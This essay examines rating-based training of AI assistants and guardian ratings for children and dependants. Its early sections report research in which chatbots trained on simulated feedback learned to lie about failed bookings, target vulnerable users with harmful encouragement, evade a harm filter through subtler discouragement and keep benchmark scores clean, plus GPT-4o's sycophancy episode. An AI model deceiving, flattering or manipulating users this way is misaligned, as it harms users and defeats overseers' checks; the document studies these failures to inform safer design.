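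A delayed rating helps when people eventually see the result for themselves, as when a traveller arrives at the airport and finds they have no ticket. But many people learn from the assistant itself how its work turned out. Lang and colleagues mention a system that manages someone's assets and assures them that the value is rising when it isn't. Their analysis excludes this case by assuming that what people see depends only on the state of the world. This may be the most important case for rating a year's financial advice, since the same system could choose the investments and write the annual summary that the client bases the rating on.

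### What simulated users taught a chatbot

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would produce these strategies. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models. The simulated users gave positive or negative feedback, and the researchers trained the chatbot on it. They repeated this process until user satisfaction stopped rising.

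The conversations covered emotional support, travel booking, advice on risky choices, and politics. The simulated users rewarded bad behaviour in ways that some real people might. In the support conversations, for instance, they preferred a chatbot that endorsed a harmful plan to one that questioned it.

Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds of training. The chatbot learned to endorse harmful plans and to agree with users' politics, however extreme. It also learned to respond to failed bookings by telling users that the booking had gone through, or by talking them out of the trip so that the failure wouldn't come up. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma-2, developed the same problems.

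The advice conversations are the closest to retrospective rating. Simulated users who were unsure about a risky choice made a decision, lived with the result for a while, and then gave further feedback. The researchers made the risky choice feel good at first, so the chatbot learned to play down the risks and steer users towards it. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic, but it shows that waiting for an outcome offers little protection if users give their rating after the pleasant consequences but before the unpleasant ones.

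In another experiment, most users in the support conversations rewarded good advice, and only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from details of their background and encouraged only them, while it continued to give everyone else sound advice. An example with invented ratings shows why training favours this:

| Chatbot's behaviour | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average |
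|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.45 |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.05 |
| Harmful encouragement only for the 2% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.50 |

The policy most harmful to vulnerable users has the highest average satisfaction, 0.05 above the average for good advice. A company that tracked this average would see a small improvement.

On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot that targeted the 2% scored the same as it had before training. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, so the scores could have given a developer false confidence.

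Williams and colleagues also used another AI model to remove conversations it flagged as harmful before the chatbot trained on them. This reduced the harm in some settings. In the booking conversations, however, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to use more gentle discouragement, which was harder for the filter to detect. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, so reading that reasoning might not have alerted anyone.

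No real users took part, for reasons of ethics and cost. The experiments therefore show that training can find vulnerable users if they exist, but not how many exist or how strongly they would reward harmful replies. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried training on conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase. This result is mildly reassuring about manipulation over weeks, but it may reflect only the limits of the training method.

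### How ChatGPT became sycophantic

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 showed how real feedback can shift a deployed assistant. According to OpenAI, the updated model, which was behind ChatGPT at the time, flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. In its early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the added reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down, together with the other changes, weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. On this account, user feedback was a likely contributor but not the only cause, and OpenAI didn't publish a test that separated the effects of the changes.

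OpenAI's checks before launch also relied on users' opinions. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched it anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

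Its other promise, to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, addresses flattery that people tire of. It is less useful when the flattery keeps pleasing them, because a person may be sincerely satisfied with an assistant that has praised them for six months.

### People prefer the assistant that agrees with them

An experiment on real people suggests that flattery can work well. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with an AI model set up either to endorse their behaviour or to challenge it.

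After the conversation, people the model had endorsed were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and some described the model that had echoed their views as objective or fair.

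The same replies therefore distorted people's judgement and earned better ratings. Participants rated the replies immediately, so the study can't show how they would have rated them a month later. Some might have regretted not apologising. But someone who never apologises doesn't find out what an apology would have achieved, and may remember the assistant as the only one who understood them.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training turns such preferences into behaviour. They consider questions where the user holds a false belief, and compare replies that agree with it and replies that correct it. If the reward model gives every agreeing reply the same score, and every correcting reply another, their result reduces to

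odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × gap)

Here the gap is how much higher agreeing replies score than correcting ones, and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores. If a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time before training, the gap is 0.5 and β is 1, training raises the odds of agreement from 0.43 to 0.71, so the trained model agrees 41% of the time. A few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can also make the model agree more often, even if correcting replies score higher on average.

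Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing replies that agree with the user just enough to stop sycophancy from rising. In the example, the penalty would be 0.5. But the developer has to know which beliefs are false, which is much easier for arithmetic than for a quarrel between friends.

### How strongly ratings favour agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) question whether human feedback rewards agreement as broadly as this suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they examined three large collections of people's choices between chatbot replies. They used an AI judge to score how much each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

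The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common outcome. The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. It is useful for an assistant to learn from such choices to agree with correct claims, but it may also learn to agree too readily.

Chatbot Arena is a public site where people compare replies to their own questions. When users made mistaken claims about morality or their relationships, voters there favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which gathered choices from annotators in five countries to study differences in values, the margin was −2.3 points. The two collections differ in other ways too, but people probably tolerate flattery more when they are its target. If so, a service that relies on its users' ratings will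 get more of this bias than one that relies on outside annotators.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested personalisation and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models. They advise developers to recruit more representative raters and to check and rebalance the data before training, so that training doesn't reward agreement where people need correction.

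The paper, dated October 2026, offers a research team's advice and does not describe how Meta trains its products. In the same year, Meta described training its social chatbots on predicted hearts, thumbs-up and continued conversation. At least one large company therefore still trains its assistants partly on user feedback, well after the episode at OpenAI.

### How far a chatbot can move people

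Ratings would soon lose their value if assistants could easily change what people believe, but the best evidence so far suggests that covert persuasion in everyday use is weak. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with the usual features, including web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they instructed some of the chatbots to argue against their user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

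After five weeks, the argument had come up in conversations with only a third of these participants. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen to create more openings for it, but 40% of participants still never encountered it.

Eight weeks of this moved support for a basic income by 1 percentage point, which could be chance. A separate group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks, then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. That moved support by 21 points. On a broader index of three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively. Chatbots can be very persuasive once a conversation turns to the subject, but how often that happens is limited by what people are interested in talking about.

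This is reassuring about political opinions but weaker evidence about ratings, because an assistant can influence what someone thinks of its help even when no rare topic comes up. In any reply, it can sound confident, praise the user or leave out a failure. A feed has even more control because it determines the subject.

Another part of the study supports this concern. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable picture and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Such an influence would still be present if a service asked for a rating after a week.

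The chatbot in this experiment also followed a fixed instruction, whereas training on ratings would select whatever worked best, and could exploit very small effects. If a new version of an assistant raised ratings by 0.034 standard deviations purely by influencing the people who rate it, a company could detect the increase with about 14,000 raters in each group, at one rating per person. A company with millions of users could easily detect it, and might launch the new version because of it.

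### Using facts the system didn't write

One reply is to base ratings on evidence the system can't alter. The hindsight training for shopping chatbots did this by simulating what happened after a purchase without using anything the chatbot had said. Before asking for a rating, a real service could show people a bank's statement or the airline's record of a booking instead of the assistant's summary.

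This should work well against false reports and hidden failures. It doesn't help in Bob's case, because he knows which videos he watched and now approves of them. It also can't help with questions for which no independent record exists, such as whether an apology would have saved a friendship.

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call on AI companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested on people's long-term well-being. The reward for training this mode would include later outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals. They concede that these outcomes are rare, noisy and hard to trace to a particular reply, so training tends to revert to whatever signal is plentiful.

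An assistant can also change a person's regrets and goals. If it persuades someone to want less from their career, they will regret less about it and reach their goals sooner. The advice may be wise, or it may just make the person easier to satisfy, but the measured outcome would be the same. Debt, sleep and exam results are harder to influence through persuasion, but they cover only part of what people care about, and somebody has to decide that they matter.

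### Asking people before and after

A service could also ask for a person's judgment before influencing them, and act only if their earlier and later judgments agree. Unambiguous desirability, the most cautious of the eight objectives, is based on this idea. It permits a policy only if every version of the person that could come about considers it at least as good as doing nothing.

Suppose people rate an activity from −5 to 5 before they start it and again after several months, with doing nothing rated 0. A Spanish course that scores 1 and then 3 passes the test because neither score is below 0. The test is meant to reject betting videos that score −3 and then 2, but it also rejects an exercise programme that scores −1 and then 4, although many people would be grateful for it. Bob's two selves disagree completely, so the system can only leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues accept that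 the test may often allow only inaction, and suggest that developers in that position consider whether to build the system at all.

The test becomes less strict if people can say in advance how they would like to change. Someone who dislikes running may still want to learn to enjoy it. Carroll and colleagues note that their model has no direct way to express such wishes and recommend adding one. In a practical version of the mode that Anderson and colleagues propose, users choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant has to explain why it disagrees, and the user can overrule it.

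Choosing a coach doesn't settle which changes the coach may cause, and slow change is hard for any such check to catch. If the service asks for a new "before" verdict each month, every step can be small enough to pass, even if the person who signed up in January would have rejected the feed they have in December. If it keeps using January's verdict forever, it has the same problem as Alice's diet. A sensible compromise might be to keep the old verdicts and occasionally show them to people, so they can at least see how much they have changed and decide whether they are happy about it.

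### Training less hard

Developers can also limit how strongly they optimize a model for high ratings, for example by keeping the new model close to the old one. This makes the model less likely to learn elaborate ways to influence people.

The formula for sycophancy shows what this achieves. In the example where a model agreed with a false belief 30% of the time before training, and agreeing replies scored 0.5 higher, the result depends on β:

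| Strength of training (β) | Agreement with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 32% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 5 | 84% |

Weak training does much less harm than strong training, but any amount makes the model more sycophantic if agreement scores higher on average. Weak training also brings less of the improvement that ratings were meant to produce. Its effects can add up over several rounds if each round starts from the model the last one produced. This buildup and the risk of alignment collapse from repeated retraining are both reasons to start each round from the original model.

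A model that rarely agrees with false beliefs before training has more protection. If it agreed only 1% of the time, a β of 1 would raise this to just 1.6%. That suggests training a model to be accurate before exposing it to user ratings. But this protection may not last. The safety-trained chatbot in the experiments by Williams and colleagues mostly behaved well at the start but learned to do harm within a few rounds.

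### Keeping ratings out of training

The audit-only rule goes further because the system never trains on ratings, so no update directly strengthens behaviour that influences the rater. Staff can also ask why the ratings rose before acting on them.

But choosing between versions by their ratings also optimises for ratings. Suppose a company tests ten equally helpful versions of an assistant, and three of them flatter users enough to raise their ratings. If the company launches the version with the highest ratings, it will pick one of those three. Shapira and colleagues show that the same thing happens with individual replies. Generating many replies and keeping the one with the highest score favours agreement if agreeing replies are common among the top scores. OpenAI made this kind of choice between versions in April 2025, when it gave more weight to good results from users who tried the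 new model than to the doubts of expert testers.

An audit is safer if low ratings can stop a launch but high ratings can't justify one. The company would then need other evidence that a version is better, such as more accurate answers or fewer failed bookings. It could also have people who haven't used the assistant review a sample of its conversations, with users' permission. These reviewers would know less about the users' lives, but the assistant would have had no chance to change their standards. A large gap between their ratings and the users' would be worth investigating, particularly among small groups of users, whose ratings barely affect the average.

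## Ratings by parents and other guardians

Some proposals would let a guardian judge a system's past recommendations, because a parent or carer may know the user's life well, while outside reviewers know little about it.

The need for guardian ratings is clearest when users can't rate recommendations themselves. A four-year-old can't say whether a month of videos was good for them, and a person with dementia may not remember what an assistant ordered last week. A guardian could also rate on behalf of someone the system has influenced. If an assistant has persuaded a man to take up day trading, his sister may be a better judge of its advice than he is.

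The sister has the weakest claim to the role, though. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) explain in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* that the standard view in medical ethics gives adults capable of deciding a "right to be wrong". On this view, doctors should respect a capable patient's refusal of treatment even if they are certain the patient will regret it. By the same reasoning, the sister shouldn't gain control of her brother's assistant merely because he is making a mistake. He could, however, give her the role before he starts taking the assistant's advice.

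### Three standards for a guardian

Doctors and relatives face a similar problem when a patient can't make their own decisions. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* defines the two standards used in medical ethics. Under substituted judgment, they choose what the patient would have chosen. Under best interests, they choose what best promotes the patient's overall well-being. A guardian can also follow their own preference, perhaps without noticing.

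Suppose a ten-year-old has watched toy unboxing videos, drum lessons and chess lessons. The child loved the toys, is learning a lot from the drumming and found the chess dull. The parent loves chess and can't stand the drums. The parent's ratings depend on the standard:

| Videos | What the child would say | What is good for the child | What the parent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy unboxing | 5 | 2 | 3 |
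| Drum lessons | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Chess lessons | 2 | 3 | 5 |

If the service gave these ratings strict priority, it would recommend toy videos when the parent predicts the child's answer, drum lessons when the parent considers the child's interests, and chess when the parent goes by their own taste. If it instead vetoed anything rated below 3, it would remove a different kind of video in each case.

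Substituted judgment is harder to apply to children than to adults. Relatives of an unconscious adult can draw on what that person valued, but a young child has no settled values. Wilkinson and colleagues consider asking about the future adult instead. They distinguish between what that adult would choose if able to go back in time and decide, and whether the adult will be glad of the choice someone made. Hannah Jones, a British girl, refused a heart transplant, later accepted one, and at 18 said she was glad she had changed her mind.

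As in Bob's case, later gratitude isn't always good evidence. A child whose parent fills the feed with chess may grow up to love chess and thank the parent, but might have been just as grateful for a feed full of drumming. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that predictions of a child's future wishes can help in judging what is in the child's interests, but can't have the same authority as an adult's own earlier wishes.

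A service that asks a parent "Was this a good recommendation?" lets the parent decide what "good" means. The service would learn more by asking separately whether the child would say the recommendation was worth watching and whether it was good for the child. Once children are old enough to rate things themselves, the service could check the parent's predictions against the children's ratings.

### How well people judge for others

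The largest body of evidence comes from end-of-life care. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates (the people who would decide for them) tried to guess the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 scenarios, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

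Accuracy also depended on the scenario. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that, in the same review, surrogates were right 79% of the time in scenarios involving the patient's current health, but only 58% of the time in those involving dementia, a condition in which patients often need someone to decide for them.

Raw accuracy can overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes. In a later study of stroke treatment, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 surrogates guessed whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. They were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed the drug would have been right slightly more often.

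Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, who also wrote the 2006 review, tested a general rule of this kind in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). They predicted that people would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

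A feed's model can draw on other children's ratings, much as this rule drew on surveys of other people's wishes, so it may predict what a child would say as accurately as a parent does. The parent can add more by judging what is good for the child and by supplying facts the model lacks, such as a recent death in the family.

People also overestimate how well they know each other. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) asked 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over how important their partners considered 11 aspects of the end of life, such as being able to communicate. On average, their answers on a four-point scale matched their partner's for 5.1 of the 11 aspects, yet more than 80% felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who felt confident were right more often, but not by enough to justify how many people were confident.

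When Meier and colleagues scored people only on whether they correctly said something was important or unimportant, the average score rose to 8.6 out of 11. Guardians may therefore be better at separating acceptable recommendations from bad ones than at giving the right number of stars, which is a reason to use their ratings as a veto. However, part of the improvement is easy to achieve, because over 90% of respondents considered some of these things important.

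It is unclear how much talking with patients improves surrogates' accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists studies in which surrogates' accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one study from 1994, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, and in another, surrogates did better after listening to patients talk about their values. The 2006 review may have been too pessimistic about the benefit of these conversations.

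Surrogates sometimes give wrong answers because they don't use the standard that researchers ask for. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 experienced surrogates, and five said they wouldn't use a tool that predicted the patient's wishes because they based decisions on the patient's best interests. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* adds that surrogates can't entirely put their own wishes aside. A parent's star rating will probably also mix the child's preferences, the child's well-being and the parent's own wishes.

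None of this research concerns feeds or chatbots, and a parent who sees a child laugh at a video has better evidence than a husband guessing what his wife would want in a coma. In a small study closer to the subject, *Can we leverage rating patterns from traditional users to enhance recommendations for children?* (2018), Madrazo Azpiazu, Green and colleagues added a million ratings by general users of a film site to a much smaller set from a children's site. With the most accurate method, the typical error in predicting children's ratings rose from 0.82 to 0.88 stars. The children mostly gave 4s and 5s, while the adults used the whole scale. Those adults were rating films for themselves, so the study doesn't test guardians' ratings, but it suggests that a service should model parents' and children's ratings separately.

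### A filter that parents and teenagers share

In *YouthCare*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a video filter that takes instructions from both parent and child. They first interviewed 11 parents and, separately, their children, aged 8 to 15. Almost all the parents restricted what their children watched, and some found checking videos in advance exhausting. The teenagers accepted some involvement but valued their privacy and disliked negotiating face to face. One said that discussions "usually end up going their ways". The teenagers preferred less direct methods, such as sending a parent videos they had enjoyed.

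YouthCare works through a chatbot on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. A parent or child gives each topic a weight from −2 (strongly dislike) to 2 (strongly like). They can also label videos as suitable or unsuitable and let an AI model work out the topics and weights. If a child gives games a 2 and the parent changes it to −1, the chatbot asks both for their reasons, passes each person's reasons to the other and invites them to reconsider. If they still disagree after a set number of rounds, the existing settings stay in place. When they then send the tool a video, it checks the video against the agreed weights and general guidelines on age and risk.

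Ten parent-teenager pairs tried the tool for 30 to 60 minutes. The teenagers usually stated their preferences first, and the parents then made small changes. Some participants, especially younger ones, struggled to express what they wanted or explain their changes. Parents and teenagers both rated the process of setting preferences at about 4.5 out of 5. Some revised their settings after seeing how the tool had assessed a video.

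The sample is very small, half the pairs had taken part in the earlier interviews, and the researchers recruited only families who were already willing to act on the risks. A one-hour trial also can't show what happens when a parent and a 15-year-old disagree for months.

To protect children's privacy, YouthCare shows parents averages by topic and type of risk instead of a list of videos. This was justified, since one mother told the researchers that her 12-year-old son deleted his viewing history. The tool also learns from videos that a parent labels unsuitable, so a guardian's judgement of individual videos can steer a filter. But YouthCare doesn't reorder the video platform's own recommendations.

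### What companies do with parents' judgements

In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds that puts learning ahead of instant answers (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT that refuses to do your kid's homework*). According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents who link their account to a teenager's can turn off features such as image generation and set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. They can't read the conversations, and OpenAI alerts them only in limited situations, such as when there are signs of serious self-harm. Parents also decide whether OpenAI may use the conversations to improve its models, and this setting is off by default. They can therefore keep conversations out of training, but they can't rate the replies.

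Parents who supervise a teenager on Instagram can see the topics that shape the teenager's recommendations, according to Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen's Algorithm and More* (2026), but the teenager chooses the topics. In October 2026, MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Meta was bringing supervision to its Meta AI app to let parents monitor and restrict what teenagers do there.

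Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025) reports that the company refined its content guidelines using over 3 million ratings from parents of whether real posts were appropriate for teenagers. By June 2026, parents had rated more than 15 million pieces of content, according to Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026). In a survey that April, fewer than 2% of the Facebook posts that Meta had recommended to teenagers drew objections from most parents. That figure doesn't include posts to which a large minority objected.

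These ratings concern teenagers in general, so a parent's answer has no direct effect on their own child's feed. Meta has also tested a button that lets supervising parents flag a post they think the company should hide from teenagers. The post then goes to Meta's staff for review.

YouTube Kids gives parents more direct influence. According to Google's *Parental controls for YouTube Kids profiles*, they can approve videos, channels and collections, and the app recommends only from those. Within that selection, Google still bases recommendations on the child's watch history and searches. Parents can also block a video for their own child or report it. If reviewers uphold a report, the video disappears from YouTube Kids for everyone, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

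None of these controls at OpenAI, Meta and YouTube Kids yet uses a parent's ratings of what their own child saw as the kind of training signal the proposals describe, or to reorder the child's recommendations. The controls block, limit and report, and Meta's surveys help to set rules for all teenagers. Other services may differ.

Some laws let parents accept or refuse personalised ranking for a child's whole feed. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, both from 2024, restrict feeds that rank posts using a minor's personal data unless a parent consents. Consenting gives a parent no influence over which posts rank first, and refusing makes the feed less personalised but not necessarily better.

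### A health question at fifteen

Suppose a 15-year-old asks an assistant about contraception, and a parent thinks nobody of that age should be reading about it. The assistant could answer fully and explain how to find a clinic, answer briefly and suggest seeing a doctor, or refuse and suggest asking a parent. It predicts how the teenager and the parent would later rate each reply:

| Reply | Teenager's rating | Parent's rating |
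|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Brief answer | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Refusal | 1.5 | 4.8 |

If the guardian's rating has priority, the assistant refuses. That rule might work for choosing a five-year-old's videos, but here the teenager may go without accurate information or look for it in a worse source.

If the guardian's only power is to veto replies they would rate below 3, the assistant can't give the full answer. The teenager rates the brief answer higher than the refusal, so the assistant answers briefly. The veto works as a compromise only because this parent rates the brief answer at least 3. If the parent rated it 2.9, only the refusal would remain, which is also the result under guardian priority.

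A third rule shifts weight to the child with age:

score = w × teenager's rating + (1 − w) × parent's rating, where w = (age − 8) / 10

The parent's rating decides everything at 8 and nothing at 18. If both people's ratings stayed the same over the years, the assistant's reply would change as follows:

| Age | Full answer | Brief answer | Refusal | Reply chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.74 | 3.28 | 3.48 | Refusal |
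| 13 | 3.05 | 3.30 | 3.15 | Brief answer |
| 14 | 3.36 | 3.32 | 2.82 | Full answer |
| 15 | 3.67 | 3.34 | 2.49 | Full answer |

A parent who understood the formula could still change the result at 15 by exaggerating. If they rated the full answer 1 and the brief answer 5, the scores would be 3.52 and 3.88, and the assistant would give the brief answer. The teenager could also exaggerate.

Age is also a crude way to determine who should decide. Wilkinson and colleagues note that doctors usually assess a young person's capacity separately for each decision. They also consider how complex the decision is, how serious and reversible its consequences are, and how much harm overruling the young person would do. Reading about contraception doesn't commit the teenager to anything, and not knowing about it could have lasting consequences, so there is a strong case for giving the full answer.

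The same formula does badly if the 15-year-old asks for a plan to eat nothing for five days. Suppose the teenager would rate the plan 4.5 and the parent would rate it 1, while a reply that declines and offers help would get a 2 from the teenager and a 5 from the parent. The formula favors the plan, which scores 3.45 against 2.9 for the other reply. The parent's veto gives the better result here.

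A sensible rule would weight the parent's and child's ratings according to the request as well as the child's age, and would set some limits that neither person's ratings could override. Medical ethics already places such a limit on parents, who usually may not make decisions likely to cause their child serious harm. But someone has to set those limits, and people who disagree about contraception will also disagree about which replies about it are harmful.

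### What the guardian sees, and what it costs

A guardian usually sees only part of what happened. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* explains that parents see at most ten broad topics from the past week's conversations with Meta AI, but not the messages themselves. The topic "Health and Well-being" covers physical health, emotional health, healthcare and substance use, so a parent can't tell a question about a sprained ankle from one about drugs. A rating based on that label would mostly reflect the parent's guess about the conversation, and a system trained on such ratings could learn to look good to the parent instead of serving the teenager.

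Showing parents the full conversation would make their ratings better informed, but a teenager who expects a parent to read everything may stop asking some questions. These would probably be about sex, drugs or trouble at home, where a good answer matters a great deal. The parent would then rate only the harmless conversations, and might rate them highly.

A service could partly avoid this problem by letting teenagers choose which recommendations a parent sees and rates, since the teenagers Zhao and colleagues interviewed were happy to share videos they liked. It could also show parents typical replies to other teenagers' questions, without identifying who asked. Similarly, parents in Meta's surveys rate posts without learning what their own child watched.

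Some guardians abuse or exploit the people in their care. A parent who is hurting a child could give low ratings to every reply that mentions a helpline, and a carer who is stealing from an older person could do the same to advice about checking bank statements. This is harder to notice than a block, because the user still gets recommendations and may never realize that some are missing. Users should therefore be able to see what their guardian has rated, and guardians' ratings should not affect advice about abuse or emergencies.

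The existing controls offer some protection against misuse. Meta's staff check a flagged post before hiding it, but checking ratings of private conversations in the same way would require reading the conversations. In ChatGPT, the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI then notifies the parent, which could put a child at risk. The controls end when the teenager turns 18. Guardianship of someone with dementia has no such end date, so a service would need other occasions to check whether the guardian is still the right person to give ratings.
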